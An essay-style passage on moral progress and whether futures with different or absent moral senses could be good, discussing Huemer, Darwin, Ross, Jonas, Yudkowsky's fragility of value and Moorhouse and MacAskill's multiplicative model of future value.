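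A change also gains support if societies arrive at it independently. If two peoples who had never met both gave up human sacrifice, that would add a good deal to the evidence. A colony's laws add nothing if they were taken from its conqueror.

The most direct evidence would be that our ancestors would have agreed with us if they had known what we know. We can't ask them, but some came close to agreeing even without that knowledge. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, notes that George Washington owned slaves but supported abolition in principle, and that his will provided for his slaves to be freed after his wife's death. Because his view went against his own interest, it is hard to attribute the later change to fashion. It is harder to say whether the peasant horrified by our empty churches would have come to agree with us. If he thought unbelief sent people to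 hell, he had a humane reason to oppose it, and whether he would change his mind once informed depends on whether he was right about hell.

The forgetful people couldn't run any of these tests on their rejection of slavery, because they have no record that anyone ever accepted it.

### Why values became more liberal

Huemer makes the boldest case that the change was progress. He finds that attitudes have become more liberal on war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, racial segregation, torture, execution and colonisation. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects their dignity and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. In 1804 the sitting US vice-president killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over some disparaging remarks, which would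 be unthinkable now.

Huemer denies that the changes could be a random walk, because they fit a single coherent outlook, have run in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. If each of his nine issues had been equally likely to move either way, the chance of all nine moving in the liberal direction would be 1 in 512. That figure overstates the case because the issues are connected. People who had learned to argue against slavery, for example, could use the same arguments against segregation. Huemer also chose the nine issues already knowing which way each had moved.

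He says it is hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way, but he mentions elsewhere in the paper that the ancient Greeks were more accepting of homosexuality than many religious communities are today. Attitudes on that issue have reversed at least twice. The rise of equality within societies may also be partly a return to something older. According to Cofnas, every nomadic foraging society that anthropologists have observed forbids political hierarchy, at least among men, and he infers that human societies were mostly egalitarian until people settled down to farm.

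Huemer explains the trend by arguing that liberalism is correct and people have slowly discovered this, much as they discovered the age of the Earth. On his account, some people are a little less biased than their neighbours and notice an error or two. They tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold influential positions, so they shift their society's views slightly, and the next reformers start from there. For example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but thought atheists could not be trusted to keep a promise. Once people had accepted the toleration he argued for, others could ask why it didn't extend to atheists.

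Hanson, in *Testing Moral Progress*, objects that a trend as steady as Huemer's points to some cause other than learning. A person who reasons well can't predict which way the next piece of evidence will move her, because if she could, she would have changed her mind already. Her expectations should therefore follow a random walk. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the people Huemer describes are far from ideal reasoners. He thinks they can only take seriously ideas close to the ones they grew up with, so they could spend centuries moving towards a conclusion that a better reasoner would have reached quickly.

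Hanson's own explanation is more troubling for Huemer. Much of the difference in values between nations follows a single factor that is higher in richer countries and rises suddenly when a country suddenly grows rich. Within a country, however, richer people don't hold these values more than poorer people do. Hanson concludes that living in a rich society changes people's values, and he sees no need to add that they are discovering moral truths. He also doubts that opinions have converged, because values can change everywhere and still vary as much as they did before.

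Huemer could answer that wealth buys schools and books, which help people learn more, so he would expect the correlation. Since countries usually gain schooling and money together, it is hard to tell from national averages which of them had the effect.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell also connect moral change to living conditions, in a theory that Cofnas summarises. They think our moral psychology evolved to respond to strangers as either a threat or an opportunity. Where strangers bring disease or compete for scarce food, people develop a morality that favours their own group. In safer and more prosperous conditions, they extend concern to outsiders. The theory explains why moral concern has widened and implies that it could narrow again if life became harsh.

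Cofnas thinks this can't be the whole story, because men never oppressed women for fear of catching disease from them. Women had less power, so men didn't need to consider what they wanted. On his account, most people have always disliked being bullied and push back when they can. Farming societies with armies made resistance harder, so progress was slow. One group's success then encourages others. When the American colonists declared that all men are created equal, they were disputing their own treatment. Cofnas asks why, if they had discovered a moral truth, they did not see that it applied to their slaves. As life became more peaceful, people also became more sensitive to violence and quicker to sympathise.

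He argues that neither self-interest nor sympathy is a way of detecting objective moral truths. His account also explains where the trend has been weakest. Foreigners can't vote, and in a 2017 survey 57% of likely American voters thought their government spent too much on foreign aid, which is less than 1% of the federal budget, while 6% thought it spent too little. Animals fit his account less well, as Buchanan and Powell point out, because concern for their welfare has grown even though they can't organise at all.

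Arvan (2021) argues in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* that this explanation has a gap. Followers of Hobbes, at least, can reply that if moral rules are the terms on which self-interested people can live together, then people who bargain for their own interests are a fairly good guide to what the rules should be.

We can believe in progress without settling this dispute. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer holds that cultural evolution, not objective moral truth, explains the origins of modern moral improvements. They can still be improvements if he is right. A freed slave is better off whether slavery ended because people recognised a moral truth or because they found wage labour more convenient.

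However, the cause matters a lot for the third premise. If reformers persuaded people with good arguments, we can hope that later reformers will do the same. If rising wealth was responsible, the trend may stop when growth does, or go further than we would want. If the oppressed won their rights by pushing back, future progress depends on whether badly treated people have any means of pushing back. In the council's society, few daughters refuse, and those who do are shunned by their own families.

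All these explanations also concern people who replaced one moral code with another. The reformers in Huemer's account need neighbours who can be moved by a moral argument. No past change has involved losing the moral sense altogether, as the contented people have, so the past gives us almost no reason to think that such a loss would be an improvement.

### Do people notice moral change?

The Roman historian Livy complained of the declining morals of his fellow citizens, and people have made the same complaint ever since. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) examined 177 questions about moral change that pollsters had put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of them, a majority said morality had declined, and the proportion who said so was no higher in later decades than in earlier ones. Surveys of 354,120 people in 59 other countries gave a similar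 result.

The two psychologists then asked Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years, on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.91 for the year 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020.

"The Illusion of Moral Decline" tested whether people had really become worse, using 107 survey questions about the present that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart between 1965 and 2020. About 4.5 million people responded. Some questions were specific, such as whether the respondent had carried a stranger's shopping in the past year. If conduct had been getting worse for decades, the answers should have too. They hardly changed, and the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation on average. In laboratory games that reward selfishness, cooperation rose between 1956 and 2017.

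Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the present seems worse than the remembered past because we hear more bad news than good about strangers, while our bad memories fade faster than our good ones. If they are right, people should see no decline across years they can't remember, and a study of 387 people found this pattern. Participants gave much the same rating to people living forty years before their own birth (5.05), twenty years before it (5.14) and in the year of it (5.13). The rating fell to 4.96 for the year they turned twenty and to 4.27 for 2021. Respondents of all ages placed the start of the decline at around the time they were born. Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"* repeated this experiment and gave it the highest rating for replicability. The result fits the proposed explanation but, as Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge, doesn't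 prove it.

The surveys mostly measure whether people live up to a moral code, and are weaker evidence of whether the code itself has improved. When pollsters asked how the treatment of particular groups had changed, many of the answers were positive. About 59% of respondents said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 50% said the same of gay people. So the findings neither confirm nor refute Huemer's view of the liberal trend.

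They do weaken one support for the pessimistic argument, which is that people in every age have complained that the young are getting morally worse. If people complain at the same rate whether or not conduct is getting worse, their complaints are very weak evidence that they really dislike what their successors become. The peasant's objection to our marriages is different, because he would be right that we had changed the rules.

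### Judging from a distance

Danaher argues that studying how values may change has a practical use: if some of our present values are mistaken, we might work out which changes would be progress and make them early. Judges in some American constitutional cases have already reasoned from a wish to be on the right side of history. That is sensible if later people will have learned something, but if values merely drift, the right side of history is just whichever side is popular later. Danaher adds that people who are sure their values are correct should also study the subject, because they will want to protect those values.

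Danaher answers the objection that such predictions are bound to be wrong by saying that the aim is to map the possibilities and prepare for them. A harder objection is that we can't see past our own moral outlook. People have trouble with stories that require them to endorse a morality contrary to their own, a difficulty philosophers call imaginative resistance. Danaher replies that historians and anthropologists come to understand other outlooks all the time. A historian of chemistry can work out what it was like to believe in phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, without believing in it herself.

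This shows that we might understand remote descendants, but the English philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that there is always much point in judging other ways of life. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he asked whether another way of life is a real option for us, meaning that we could take it up in our actual circumstances without losing our grip on reality or deceiving ourselves on a large scale. Nobody today can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai. Williams called our encounter with such lives notional, and saw no use in calling their outlook as a whole right or wrong. He named this view the relativism of distance, and allowed that justice might be an exception.

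If Williams is right, both arguments from ancestors rest on judgements that have little point. The peasant could not have taken up our way of life, just as we cannot take up the samurai's. But his view applies to whole ways of life, and a single practice can be revived long after the society that invented it has gone. A government could bring back judicial torture next year, so there is still a point in saying that medieval courts were wrong to use it.

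We can no more go and live in the far future than in the samurai's world, but we have some influence over what the future will be like. The change also comes one generation at a time. In the society of a hundred norms, people twenty generations apart agree on little more than half, but parents and children agree on 95, and the alternatives they disagree about are real options for both. Parents deciding whether to send a daughter to the council's first school have to judge what it teaches, even if the life her distant descendants will lead is as closed to them as the samurai's.

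## Whether a world without a moral sense could be good

The contented people have no historical precedent, so we first have to work out exactly what they lack. A conscience combines several capacities, and a people could lose one and keep the rest.

### The parts of a conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps a slave named Jim to escape. Huck was brought up to believe that this is theft from Jim's owner, and he still believes it. He feels guilty, concludes that he will go to hell, and helps Jim anyway because he is fond of him. His concern for Jim conflicts with his judgement of right and wrong, so the two must be different capacities.

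A whole people could judge conduct without caring about each other. Everyone in a town might pay their debts to the penny and be ashamed to lie, yet never cross the road to see a sick friend. They would have a moral sense, because they judge conduct and act on their judgements, but few of us would want to live there.

A people could also do without guilt. They might treat their own lies as a carpenter treats a badly cut joint, seeing the fault and correcting it without distress. Their judgements would still motivate them. They could even keep the idea of obligation, that a person must do something whether or not she wants to, without tormenting themselves when they failed.

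The ability to revise a rule for reasons is another separate capacity. The people of another morality have it, since they sometimes reform their law. If they lost it, they would still feel guilt and still shun the daughter who refused her assignment, but nobody would understand the question of whether the shunning was fair. This may be the most dangerous capacity to lose, because a people that keeps it has a way to correct its other mistakes.

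The contented people lack judgement, guilt and obligation. They have no moral rules to revise, although they can give good reasons for changing how they mend a net. How much concern they have for each other is less clear. They share food because a hungry neighbour makes them uncomfortable, but someone who only wanted to end her own discomfort could close the shutters instead.

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin considered a theory that all sympathy works this way. On this theory, seeing a hungry person revives our own memories of hunger, and we help to stop the pain of remembering. Darwin objected that a stranger's hunger should then affect us as much as a friend's, and it plainly doesn't. The contented people like one another, so their discomfort probably shows that they care about their neighbours. If so, they have kept the part of morality that Huck acted on.

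### Darwin's bees

Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a moral sense as soon as its intellect had developed about as far as ours.

The social instincts make an animal enjoy company, feel some sympathy with its fellows and do them services. One of Darwin's examples was an old blind pelican on a salt lake in Utah, so fat that its companions must have been feeding it for a long time. When such an animal also has a good memory, it can't help going over what it has done. Hunger is strong but brief, and hard to recall vividly after a meal, while the social instinct is always present. An animal that gave in to a passing desire at a companion's expense will therefore look back with dissatisfaction. Darwin thought that a swallow that migrates while her chicks are still in the nest would suffer agonies of remorse if she could picture them dying of cold and hunger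 in the north.

Language then lets the community tell its members how it wants them to behave, and sympathy makes them care what it thinks. Habit strengthens all of this. *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* stresses how unusual Darwin's account was. Many earlier writers had derived the moral feelings from self-interest, but he derived them from the affection between parents and children.

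Darwin thought social animals could develop a conscience but have a different morality from ours. As an extreme example, he wrote that if people grew up in exactly the conditions of hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. He argued that the bees would still have a conscience, because each would feel a conflict between lasting and passing impulses and would be sorry when a passing one won.

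Frances Power Cobbe, a moral philosopher and campaigner for women and animals, was appalled by Darwin's account of morality. In *Darwinism in morals, and other essays*, she objected that "right" and "useful to the species" are different ideas, and that his account left room for a moral code containing any cruelty or injustice. She warned that if people generally came to believe it, it would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". Darwin replied that she had overlooked how the bees' instincts served the good of their community, and he hoped that few people's faith in virtue rested on such a weak foundation. In 1883, the year after his death, Cobbe repeated the warning and refused to retract it.

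The evidence is against her prediction. Many people now believe that evolution shaped their moral feelings, and they don't seem to keep their promises any less often. Her point about the two ideas is much better. Darwin explains why a bee would feel that she ought to kill her brother, but she would feel this whether or not she ought to, so we can't use his account to judge which consciences are worth having. Stone adds in *Frances Power Cobbe* that answering Darwin changed Cobbe's own philosophy. She had based morality on duty, but she came to give more weight to the emotions, especially sympathy, which Darwin had called the foundation-stone of the social instinct.

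The philosopher Henry Sidgwick was less alarmed, and remarked in his review of Cobbe's book that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution" of the population question. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls. Sidgwick assumed that a clever bee could question the hive's rule, while Darwin pointed out how long clever animals can live with a rule like that. Both could be right, since infanticide was common for thousands of years before most societies turned against it.

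Four years later, in *The theory of evolution in its application to practice*, Sidgwick agreed with Darwin that the moral sense chiefly enforces habits that no society can do without. He thought that only utilitarianism, which judges actions by the happiness they produce, could satisfactorily define "good". On this view, the contented people may have lost very little, because they already have the habits a society needs.

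If Darwin is right, however, such a people is unlikely. They have affection, language and long memories, and ten thousand years should have been more than enough time for them to develop a conscience. The woman who took her neighbour's boat would later remember him standing on the beach without it, and regret what she had done. A people could remain without a conscience only if they lost something it depends on, such as sympathy or a vivid memory, or if something kept interfering with its development. Our descendants are much more likely to replace our morality with another one than to end up with none.

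But Darwin's argument has a gap, because regret isn't the same as guilt. The swallow could be miserable about her chicks without thinking she had done wrong, as a farmer can be miserable about a frost. Darwin relied on public opinion to turn regret into guilt, but a community with opinions about how its members *ought* to behave is already making moral judgements. So the contented woman might be sorry about the boat and take her neighbour some fish without either of them thinking she had wronged him. It seems possible for a people to feel plenty of regret and no guilt, and they would be fairly similar to the people on the coast.

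Darwin's argument also covers only animals with social instincts. Descendants who had been designed, or whose brains had been altered, might lack these instincts.

### Ross's two worlds

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross gave a well-known reason to think that losing the moral sense would remove something good even if it did no harm. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he described two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure, one where everybody is thoroughly virtuous and one where everybody is highly vicious. Ross thought that nobody could sincerely call these worlds equally good, so pleasure can't be the only thing that is good in itself.

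Ross expected hedonists to object that the comparison was impossible, because if virtue is simply a disposition to do whatever produces the most pleasure, the virtuous world must contain more pleasure. He answered that much pleasure and pain has nothing to do with conduct. If we give the virtuous world more disease, the two worlds can have the same balance of pleasure and pain.

The contented people are neither virtuous in the full sense nor vicious, and Ross's comparison doesn't tell us where to put them. Let P be the pleasure in each world, and let v, n and w be the value that a world gains or loses because its people are virtuous, neither, or vicious. Ross's judgement is that

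P + v > P + w, and therefore v > w.

This would be true if virtue added nothing and vice subtracted a lot, with v = n = 0 and w well below zero. The contented people's world would then be exactly as good as the virtuous one. To show that they are missing something, we need to show that v > n, which requires comparing their world with a virtuous one.

Imagine two fishing villages with the same catch, the same illnesses and the same friendships. In the first, a woman takes soup to a sick man because she thinks she ought to; in the second, she does it because she likes him and his cough worries her. Some people will think the first village slightly better, though the man himself would probably rather hear that his visitor came because she liked him. I doubt many readers feel anything like the certainty Ross expected about his own pair of worlds. A sense of duty matters most to a sick man whom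 nobody likes, and there is no such man in the second village because everyone there gets on.

The vicious world may also contain bad pleasures that the contented people's world lacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ross, he thought that some pleasures are bad, including those people take in cruelty. If the vicious people enjoy their vices, the two worlds may contain equal pleasure but not equal amounts of good pleasure.

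On Ross's own account, the contented people have some virtue, even though they have no concept of it. He counted an action as morally good if it came from a desire to do one's duty, to bring about something good, or to give someone else pleasure or spare them pain. The contented people often act from the last of these desires. But they lack the desire to do their duty, which he considered the best motive.

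Ross also made a much more extreme claim, that no amount of pleasure is equal in value to any amount of virtue. Suppose that one fisherman on the coast kept an inconvenient promise purely because he thought he should. On Ross's ranking, that act would be worth more than all the pleasure his people had felt in ten thousand years. This is very hard to believe, and the two worlds don't support it, because they contain equal pleasure and so comparing them doesn't involve trading pleasure for virtue. We can agree with Ross that virtue is good in itself and still think that a modest amount of it is worth a modest amount of happiness.

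Hedonists can reply that even the modest claim rests on an illusion. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart imagined a universe whose only inhabitant falsely believes that other people are in agony, and enjoys the thought. Smart considered this better than a universe whose only inhabitant has the same false belief and grieves over it. He thought the sadist disgusts us because real sadists hurt people, and we keep expecting harm even when there is no one to hurt. Similarly, virtuous people usually make those around them safer and happier, so we may be counting these benefits in Ross's virtuous world after agreeing to leave them out.

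This reply fits the two villages fairly well. Removing the danger from the story also removes most of the intuition, as we would expect if the danger had produced it. But the same method could explain away our belief that pleasure is valuable, since pleasure also tends to accompany good things, such as food and health. A hedonist will answer that we know pleasure is good from feeling it, without a thought experiment. That is a fair answer, but someone who has kept a difficult promise may believe that she knows the value of doing so from experience too. The reply weakens Ross's argument without showing that he was wrong.

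### Jonas and the silence of later people

Hans Jonas considered what we owe to later people and decided that their happiness was not the main thing. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) asked whether we should give schoolchildren drugs to make them want to learn, pacify aggressive people by electronically treating areas of their brains, or stimulate contentment directly, whether or not people have anything to be content about. He thought that even if everyone consented and there were no side effects, each such short cut would take something from personal dignity and move us a step "from responsible subjects to programmed behavior systems". The contented people could well have begun with a well-meant programme to calm their ancestors' tempers.

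Jonas developed the argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. In a passage that *Harper's* reprinted in *Jonas on the Duty to Subsequent Generations* (2007), he says that later people, who never asked to exist, will have the right to accuse us if we have carelessly spoiled the world or the human constitution for them. But if we spoil their constitution, they may be incapable of accusing anyone. Jonas responds, as quoted in a Claremont Review of Books review of the book, that "the absence of protest would then itself be the gravest accusation". Because we might have shaped their wishes, he would have us consult an "ought" that stands above both them and us instead of those wishes.

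*Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) reconstructs what Jonas thought this "ought" requires. He considered happiness too uncertain an idea to be the test of a truly human life. He argued instead that responsibility can exist only where there are beings able to bear it, and that humans are the only such beings we know of. Anyone who has responsibility must therefore first ensure that responsibility exists in the world, which means making sure that later people can bear it too. Strictly speaking, we owe this to the "Idea of Man" and not to any particular future person, so it doesn't matter that future people don't yet exist to claim their rights.

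In the 1972 essay, Jonas held that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness permanently outweighed happiness, and even if immorality outweighed morality. The people of another morality would pass his test because they are capable of duty, even where they are mistaken about it, but the contented people would fail. In *Technology as a Threat to the Image of Human Being*, de Oliveira (2025) explains that for Jonas, real human beings have always been capable of both justice and guilt, and anyone who wished to abolish this ambiguity would be wishing to abolish human freedom. Jonas feared that the perfected person of utopia would be a "flattened, behaviorally conditioned homunculus".

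Jonas claims too much in his remark about silence. If our descendants were incapable of protest, they would be silent whether or not we had wronged them, so their silence would be no evidence either way. We could treat it as an accusation only if we already knew that they ought to have been able to protest. Jonas is right that we can't count their contentment in our favour, just as we couldn't count the approval that the council taught its schoolchildren. But he still needs a separate argument that the missing capacity matters.

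His argument that responsibility must provide for its own future is meant to fill this gap. Tiarsmith (2013) argues similarly in *On the Outcry of Mute Things* that we can't consistently hold that a moral principle binds everyone while not caring whether anybody will be left for it to bind, so the principle must include a duty to preserve the conditions it depends on. However, many duties don't work like this. A town's duty to put out fires doesn't require it to keep something burning, or to keep a fire brigade after the last building has gone. Whether the world needs people who can bear responsibility seems to depend on whether there is anything left that needs looking after.

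Contented people with no sense of duty would usually still look after those who needed care. Jonas's favourite example was a newborn baby, whose mere breathing, he thought, obliges everyone nearby to take care of it. These people would pick the baby up because they are fond of babies. They would be less reliable in caring for things that nobody is fond of or ever sees. Darwin observed that animals direct their sympathy only towards members of their own community, and a people guided by affection alone might empty a distant bay of fish without considering the strangers who lived on it. This is a good reason to want some descendants to have a sense of duty, but it shows only that this sense is useful, and Jonas wanted to show that it was more than that.

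Jonas turned to nature for that. According to Chernilo's *Responsibility* (2017), he argued first that every living thing works to keep itself alive, so its continuation has value for it. Because this is true whatever humans think, he concluded that the value is objective. He then took it as an axiom that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself. Someone who denied this and recommended freedom from all purposes, as he thought the doctrine of nirvana does, would be making that freedom her purpose. In the remaining steps, as Tiarsmith explains them, whatever is good in itself ought to exist, and this becomes a duty to protect it when it comes within our power.

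The usual objection is that we can't derive how things ought to be from how they are. Jonas answered that this rule assumes nature has no value in it, which is itself a metaphysical claim. Tiarsmith doesn't think this answer works, because even a nature full of purposes contains both good and evil actions, so we can't use its purposes to tell them apart. He also worries that the argument proves too much, because it makes every living thing good in itself, with a claim on anyone who has power over it. Jonas dealt with this by ranking the human freedom to choose our own ends above all other purposes.

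The supposed paradox is not very convincing either. A person can think that purposes have no value in themselves without trying to eliminate them, just as she can think that stamps have no value without trying to destroy them.

*Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects instead that Jonas's foundation would lose its universal validity if even one person felt no responsibility for a newborn. This standard is too strict. We don't conclude that tomatoes have no colour just because a few people can't see red.

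Even if we accept the axiom, it doesn't count against the contented people. They catch fish, bring up children and read old histories, so they have many purposes. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin's idea that we should want *valuing* to continue would also favour them, since they value many things. To show that they have lost something, Jonas needs his further claim that a capacity for responsibility ranks above all other purposes, but the striving of living things doesn't support that claim. Near the end of the 1972 essay, he admits that he is stuck, because modern science has undermined the very idea of a norm just when our power makes norms most necessary.

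### What people hope their descendants will be like

To apply the fixed standard, we need to know what people now value when they imagine the future. In 2013 the psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues published *Collective Futures*, a set of eight studies in which they asked a total of 595 people to imagine society in 2050 after a particular change. In one study, society had limited climate change. In two others, it had relaxed its abortion laws or legalised marijuana, and in the remaining five, a religious group had become more powerful.

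Participants rated how this society would differ from today's in its problems, such as crime and inequality, and in its progress in areas such as education and technology. They also rated its people's values and how warm, competent and moral those people would be. The researchers then compared these ratings with what participants were willing to do now to bring about or prevent the change, such as acting on climate change or voting for a Muslim politician.

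Expected benevolence, meaning how warm and moral participants thought people would be in 2050, was the only expectation that consistently predicted present attitudes across the different topics after controlling for the others. Participants who thought a change would make people kinder and more decent tended to support it, while their expectations about crime or technology predicted their support much less reliably.

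The studies averaged only about 74 people each, and they can't establish the direction of causation. Someone who already wants legal marijuana may picture its users as pleasant for that reason. Still, the result suggests that people thinking about the future care a good deal about the character of those who will live in it.

It tells us less about conscience, because the researchers' measure of benevolence combined warmth with morality. The contented people are warm but have no morality, so they would score high on one part of the measure and low on the other. Nobody in these studies had to choose between kind descendants without principles and principled descendants who were rather cold. I guess most people would choose the kind ones as neighbours but hesitate before leaving them in charge of the world.

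### Offering them a conscience

Suppose we could send the contented people a teacher whose pupils would all acquire a moral sense, along with guilt and indignation. Some old friendships would end over boats, but the pupils would at last understand the trials and apologies in their history books.

A hedonist would keep the teacher at home. The contented people's world is already as good as any other with the same amount of happiness, and the lessons would lower the total. She would change her mind only if she thought that they would be safer with a conscience. (Whether a world can stay good for long when nobody in it aims at the good is a separate matter.)

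Ross would send the teacher. He could admit that the contented people's lives contain much that is good, including a kind of virtue, but on his ranking a sense of duty is worth almost any loss of happiness. Someone who accepts his list of goods but not his ranking would first want to know how much misery the lessons would cause, and might well decide against them if the contented people were as happy as they seem.

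Jonas would consider the happiness of those on the coast irrelevant. He would say that it was wrong to let such a people come about, and that their failure to complain excuses nobody. Those of us who don't share his metaphysics can still agree that their contentment proves little, especially if somebody deliberately calmed their ancestors.

By the moving standard, nothing needs putting right, since the contented people value their life and would find the offer baffling. By the fixed standard, most of us would value their peace and affection very highly, but would also be sorry that nobody there could ever see that someone had been wronged. How sorry we should be depends largely on how far their kindness extends. They have always lived among people they like. If a boat full of starving strangers arrived when food was short, they would have no affection for the strangers and no idea that they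 owed them anything.

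## How much moral difference a good future can bear

If the boat of starving strangers landed among the people with a different morality, their hosts would feed them because the law on guests requires it. By spring, the council would have assigned each of the strangers a trade and a spouse. These people have the sense of duty that the contented people lack, but it sometimes leads them to do things we think are wrong.

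By the fixed standard, their world is worse than it would be if they shared our values, but it is hard to say how much worse. Value might fall gradually as a society's moral code moves away from ours, so a society that got nine-tenths of morality right would be about nine-tenths as good. Or a single important difference might remove most of the value.

### The mind that never gets bored

In *Value is Fragile*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it are inherited reliably and in detail from human morality. He would welcome a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like us, trade goods we can't imagine and enjoy pleasures we can't empathise with. But he thinks we would get such a future only if something in it still cared about discovery, variety and experience.

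He imagines a mind that has all our values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time, in every part of the universe it can reach. By its own values, the millionth replay is as good as the first. In another example, a mind enjoys the feeling of having helped a friend or made a discovery but doesn't care whether it has really done so. In a third, a mind makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. He thinks that losing any one of several values would ruin the future, but he doesn't think this is true of every value.

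Yudkowsky argues that our kind of boredom is a peculiarity of how we evolved. A mind with a goal needs to explore until it finds a good way of achieving it, and after that it usually does best by repeating what works. People often object that such an intelligent mind would surely notice that it was wasting its time, but Yudkowsky answers that it would think this a waste only if it already valued novelty for its own sake.

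The economist Robin Hanson had read all the posts behind the essay and still disagreed. He asked whether this meant the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human values. Yudkowsky replied in *What is human morals and metamorals*, a page of comments on the essay, that the path evolution took looks fortunate because we judge it by the values it gave us. He openly uses something like a fixed standard here.

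Yudkowsky's argument is less damning for people with a different morality than it first appears. His *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, though he admitted that making such a list was a fool's errand. He thought that without any one of them we would lose most of the future's expected value, but that we might want to befriend an alien species that had only these three. The council's people have all three. They grieve for the daughter they shun, and presumably they get tired of the same songs. So someone could believe that value is fragile and still think that a people can disagree with us about marriage, property and punishment without losing most of what we care about.

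The argument also depends on how hard somebody is pushing the future in one direction. If a town council cared slightly too little about music, the town would have fewer concerts. But a mind that placed no value on music and could rearrange every star would leave no violins, because it would use the wood for something it valued more.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), explains the general mechanism, called extremal Goodhart. Two sets of values can agree closely over a familiar range of choices and disagree outside it. In a forest, for example, sweeter fruit may also tend to be more nourishing, so a monkey that picks the sweetest fruit eats well. But a chemist who searched all possible substances for the sweetest would probably find one with no nourishment in it. The harder we search for the best outcome by a slightly wrong measure, the less we can rely on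 the result being good by the right measure. Carlsmith adds that this is far from proving that values must be exactly right, because nobody has said in enough detail when the two sets of values stop agreeing.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that a dull universe also requires a single agent to gain and keep an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. The council has no such power. It governs by custom, families argue with it in public, and it sometimes gives way. If it could redesign every living thing to suit its idea of a well-placed life, the fragility argument would apply to it much more strongly.

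### Multiplying and averaging

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill reach a related conclusion without imagining one all-powerful mind. They think that if people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes, very few of the futures in which we survive would be at least half as good as the best we could feasibly achieve.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that since farming began, most people have lived in societies that kept slaves, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty, and that often even the victims did not realise these things were wrong. They think we are living through a moral catastrophe too, partly because tens of billions of farmed animals a year lead miserable lives. People with other moral outlooks condemn the present for different reasons. Environmentalists point to the loss of species, socialists to inequality,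 opponents of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and many religious believers to the spread of unbelief. These groups disagree about what is wrong, but each thinks that one widely tolerated flaw has deprived the world of much of its value. We think the same about the council's treatment of daughters who refuse.

Ending poverty and war might not be enough to make the future good. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything harmless, and living on an unspoiled Earth. Even this world might treat conscious digital minds as property, or accept some suffering that no amount of happiness can make up for. Or its people might fill other planets with "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. That would waste almost everything those planets could have offered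 if autonomy matters, but keeping the machines out would be a mistake if only experience matters, and the inhabitants might never notice either error.

They suggest that one flaw could do so much damage because a future's value may be the product of several factors. Suppose there are five, such as happiness, friendship, knowledge, variety and freedom, each scored from 0 to 1. We can then compare multiplying the scores with averaging them.

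| Scores | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on all five | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 on four, 0.2 on freedom | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 on four, 0 on freedom | 0 | 0.64 |

The middle row could stand for the people of another morality. Their lack of freedom makes their world 15% less valuable than the one in the first row if we average, and 75% less valuable if we multiply. If a council abolished free choice completely, its world would still be worth 0.64 under averaging but would be worth nothing under multiplication.

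Whether great futures are rare also depends on whether we multiply the factors or average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give each of five factors a random score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely, and multiply the scores. The average future is then worth about 0.03. A future that beats three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, while one that beats 99.9% of them is worth 0.48. About 1.5% of futures are at least half as good as that one. If we average the same scores instead, the future that beats 99.9% of the others is worth 0.87, and about 69% of futures are at least half as good.

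The two researchers support multiplying with the example of someone who has good friends, enough money and satisfying work but suffers from severe depression. Only the depression keeps her life from being excellent, yet her wellbeing may be closer to a typical person's than to that of the luckiest people. Averaging seems to understate the harm the depression does. But multiplying can overstate it, since her friendships are still worth something to her however bad the depression gets.

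If value is a product and a people has zero freedom, the total is zero whatever else their lives contain. The council could then cure a plague among its children without making its world any better, which is very hard to believe. A similar claim about consciousness is much easier to accept, because it is hard to see what good a symphony does if nobody is conscious.

Probably neither method is right for every factor. Consciousness may multiply the value of everything else, while happiness, friendship and knowledge can partly make up for one another. Boredom is harder to classify, because one good afternoon repeated forever would be a terrible waste of a universe but not obviously worthless. Carlsmith dislikes experience machines, but he would give up a lot to get a universe full of them instead of one full of paperclips.

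A simple product also can't account for suffering. A factor such as happiness should be able to fall below zero, but if two factors were negative, their product would be positive, and a world that was bad in two ways would count as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid this by keeping every score between 0 and 1, but their toy model then leaves out futures worse than nothing.

We disagree about how much freedom matters to the lives of the council's people. Some of us believe that a woman whose elders chose her work and her husband has hardly lived a life of her own, so the other goods in her life lose most of their value. Others see freedom as one good among several and would weigh it against her affection for her husband and her pride in her trade. Arithmetic can't settle this disagreement, but it shows how much our judgment of their lives depends on it.

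### Far from the best, but still good

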